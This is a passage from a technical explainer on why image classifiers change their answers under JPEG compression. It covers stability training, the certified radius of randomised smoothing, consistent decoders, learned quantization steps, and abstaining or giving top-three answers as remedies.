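Neither version of the loss directly penalizes flips. Suppose there are two classes and the probability of the first falls from 60% to 40%. The predicted class changes, and the relative entropy is 0.08. If the probability instead falls from 99% to 80%, the predicted class stays the same, but the relative entropy is 0.18. Much of the loss in stability training therefore comes from images whose predicted class was not at risk of changing.

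### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing uses the original classifier to label many noisy copies of an image, then returns the most common label. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) use it to turn a classifier that works well in Gaussian noise into one with a proven minimum distance from an individual image to the decision boundary. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) also defines the smoothed classifier.

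Suppose the original classifier labels a share p of the noisy copies as class A, where p is more than one half. If an attacker moves the image by a distance t, the noisy copies all move with it. The guarantee depends on how many of them can leave the region labelled A.

The worst possible region holds a share p of the old cloud and as little as possible of the new one. The new cloud is denser than the old one ahead of the image and thinner behind it, and the ratio of their densities depends only on position along the direction of the attacker's move. The worst region is therefore everything behind a flat plane at right angles to that move.

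For a share p of the old cloud to lie behind this plane, the plane must be σΦ⁻¹(p) ahead of the image. After the move, the remaining distance is σΦ⁻¹(p) − t, so the share of noisy copies that still receive class A is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − t/σ).

This is more than one half, and the smoothed classifier keeps its answer, as long as t is smaller than the certified radius

σΦ⁻¹(p).

The calculation uses the flip-probability formula in reverse to convert an error rate of 1 − p into a distance. This distance is only an estimate for an ordinary classifier, since it assumes a flat boundary, but it is a guarantee for the smoothed classifier with a boundary of any shape, because a flat boundary is the worst case.

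With noise of σ = 0.5, certifying a radius of 0.5 requires the classifier to give 84% of the noisy copies the same label, and certifying a radius of 1.16 requires 99%. Cohen and colleagues' smoothed classifier labelled 49% of ImageNet photographs correctly with a guarantee that no change shorter than 0.5 would alter the label.

Compression error is usually much larger than the certified radius. For a 224 by 224 photograph at quality 25, its length is about 13. The guarantee does not cover an error this large, but an image can move many times its certified radius and still keep its class, so testing is needed to find out whether it does.

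Testing more noisy copies can't extend the guarantee far enough, because the developer has to estimate p from a sample. If 100,000 noisy copies all receive the same label, p is at least 99.993% with 99.9% confidence, which gives a certified radius of 3.8σ. A radius of 13 would require σ = 3.4, which is more than three times the difference between black and white and would make any photograph unrecognisable.

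CIFAR-10 images have fewer pixels, so their errors are smaller. The mildest JPEG level in Kireev and colleagues' tests has an average error of 1.59. With σ = 0.5, a certificate can cover an error of that size if 99.93% of the noisy copies agree, but few images are likely to meet this condition in such heavy noise.

*An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes two extensions. One adds adversarial training to enlarge the certified radius, and the other uses stronger noise in some directions so that the guarantee covers larger changes there. For JPEG, the noise could be strongest in the patterns that compression damages most. But the certificate has to cover the combined error in all 150,528 directions, so even noise with the same shape as the compression error would have to be about 100 times as strong as that error. A differently shaped guarantee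 could help much more with errors that occupy only a few directions.

### Consistent formats and decoders

The simplest repair is to process every image the same way. If all devices used the same JPEG decoder, the flips that Cidon and colleagues traced to decoders would disappear. Resizing images by the same method in training and deployment would remove another difference.

Consistent processing makes different devices give the same answer, but that answer can still be wrong. It also can't remove differences that arise before the software receives the image. In Cidon and colleagues' experiment, converting raw files with a single program helped only a little, and three of the five phones did not offer raw files.

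Turning off colour subsampling reduces the compression error but makes files larger. This should help most when the classifier relies on fine colour detail. The rounding error remains, but an encoder can shift it towards patterns the classifier relies on less.

### Compression designed for classifiers

Zheng, Salamah and colleagues showed how much a better distribution of the rounding error can achieve. Their method learns the quantization steps by replacing rounding with a smooth approximation during training. It assigns each multiple of the step near a coefficient a probability that falls quickly with distance from the coefficient, then uses the average of these multiples, weighted by probability. It also estimates the file size from these probabilities, because common values take up fewer bits than rare ones.

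The main benefit is smaller files. For ResNet18 on bird photographs, the learned steps reduced the file size from 8.74 to 1.74 bits per pixel with no loss of accuracy. On ImageNet, the largest reduction without loss of accuracy was about 60%. At very small file sizes, the learned steps recovered only part of the lost accuracy. MobileNetV2's accuracy on the bird photographs was 63.4% with large files. It fell to 40.9% with ordinary JPEG at 0.25 bits per pixel, and was 52.5% with the learned steps at a similar size.

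A single set of step sizes, trained on the average loss of three networks, worked about as well as a separate set for each network. Any ordinary JPEG decoder can open the resulting files, because a JPEG file contains its own step sizes. But the new step sizes must be used when the image is saved, so the method cannot help with photographs that a phone or website has already compressed.

In the experiments, the software cropped and resized each photograph to fit the network before compression. A camera compresses first, and later resizing turns coarse patterns into finer ones or the reverse, so the best steps for a camera may be different. Zheng, Salamah and colleagues measured accuracy, not instability, so it is unknown how many individual answers the new steps would stabilise.

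### Three answers or none

An application can also make flips less harmful by giving several answers instead of one. When Cidon and colleagues counted a classification as correct if the true class was among the top three, accuracy and instability both improved by about 30%. A swap between first and second place doesn't matter under this rule, but some instability remains because the true class can still drop from third to fourth. People also have to choose among the three answers themselves.

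Alternatively, the classifier can decline to answer when an image seems close to the decision boundary. Low confidence is an easy warning sign to check and would flag most of the unstable photographs in Cidon and colleagues' experiment, but it would also reject many photographs whose answers are stable.

Randomised smoothing allows a stricter rule, under which the smoothed classifier answers only if the certified radius is at least t. Two images that receive different answers must then be at least 2t apart, because the predicted class cannot change within a distance t of either image. With t = 0.5, two versions of a photograph less than 1 apart can never receive contradictory answers, although the classifier may answer for one and decline for the other. The rule offers no protection against larger differences, such as typical JPEG errors.

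A service that has the original photograph can test directly whether compression changes the label. It can compress the photograph at several quality settings, classify every version and decline to answer if the labels differ. JPEG encoding involves no randomness, so the result is exact for the encoder and settings tested. The test takes one run of the classifier per setting, far fewer than the thousands that randomised smoothing requires.
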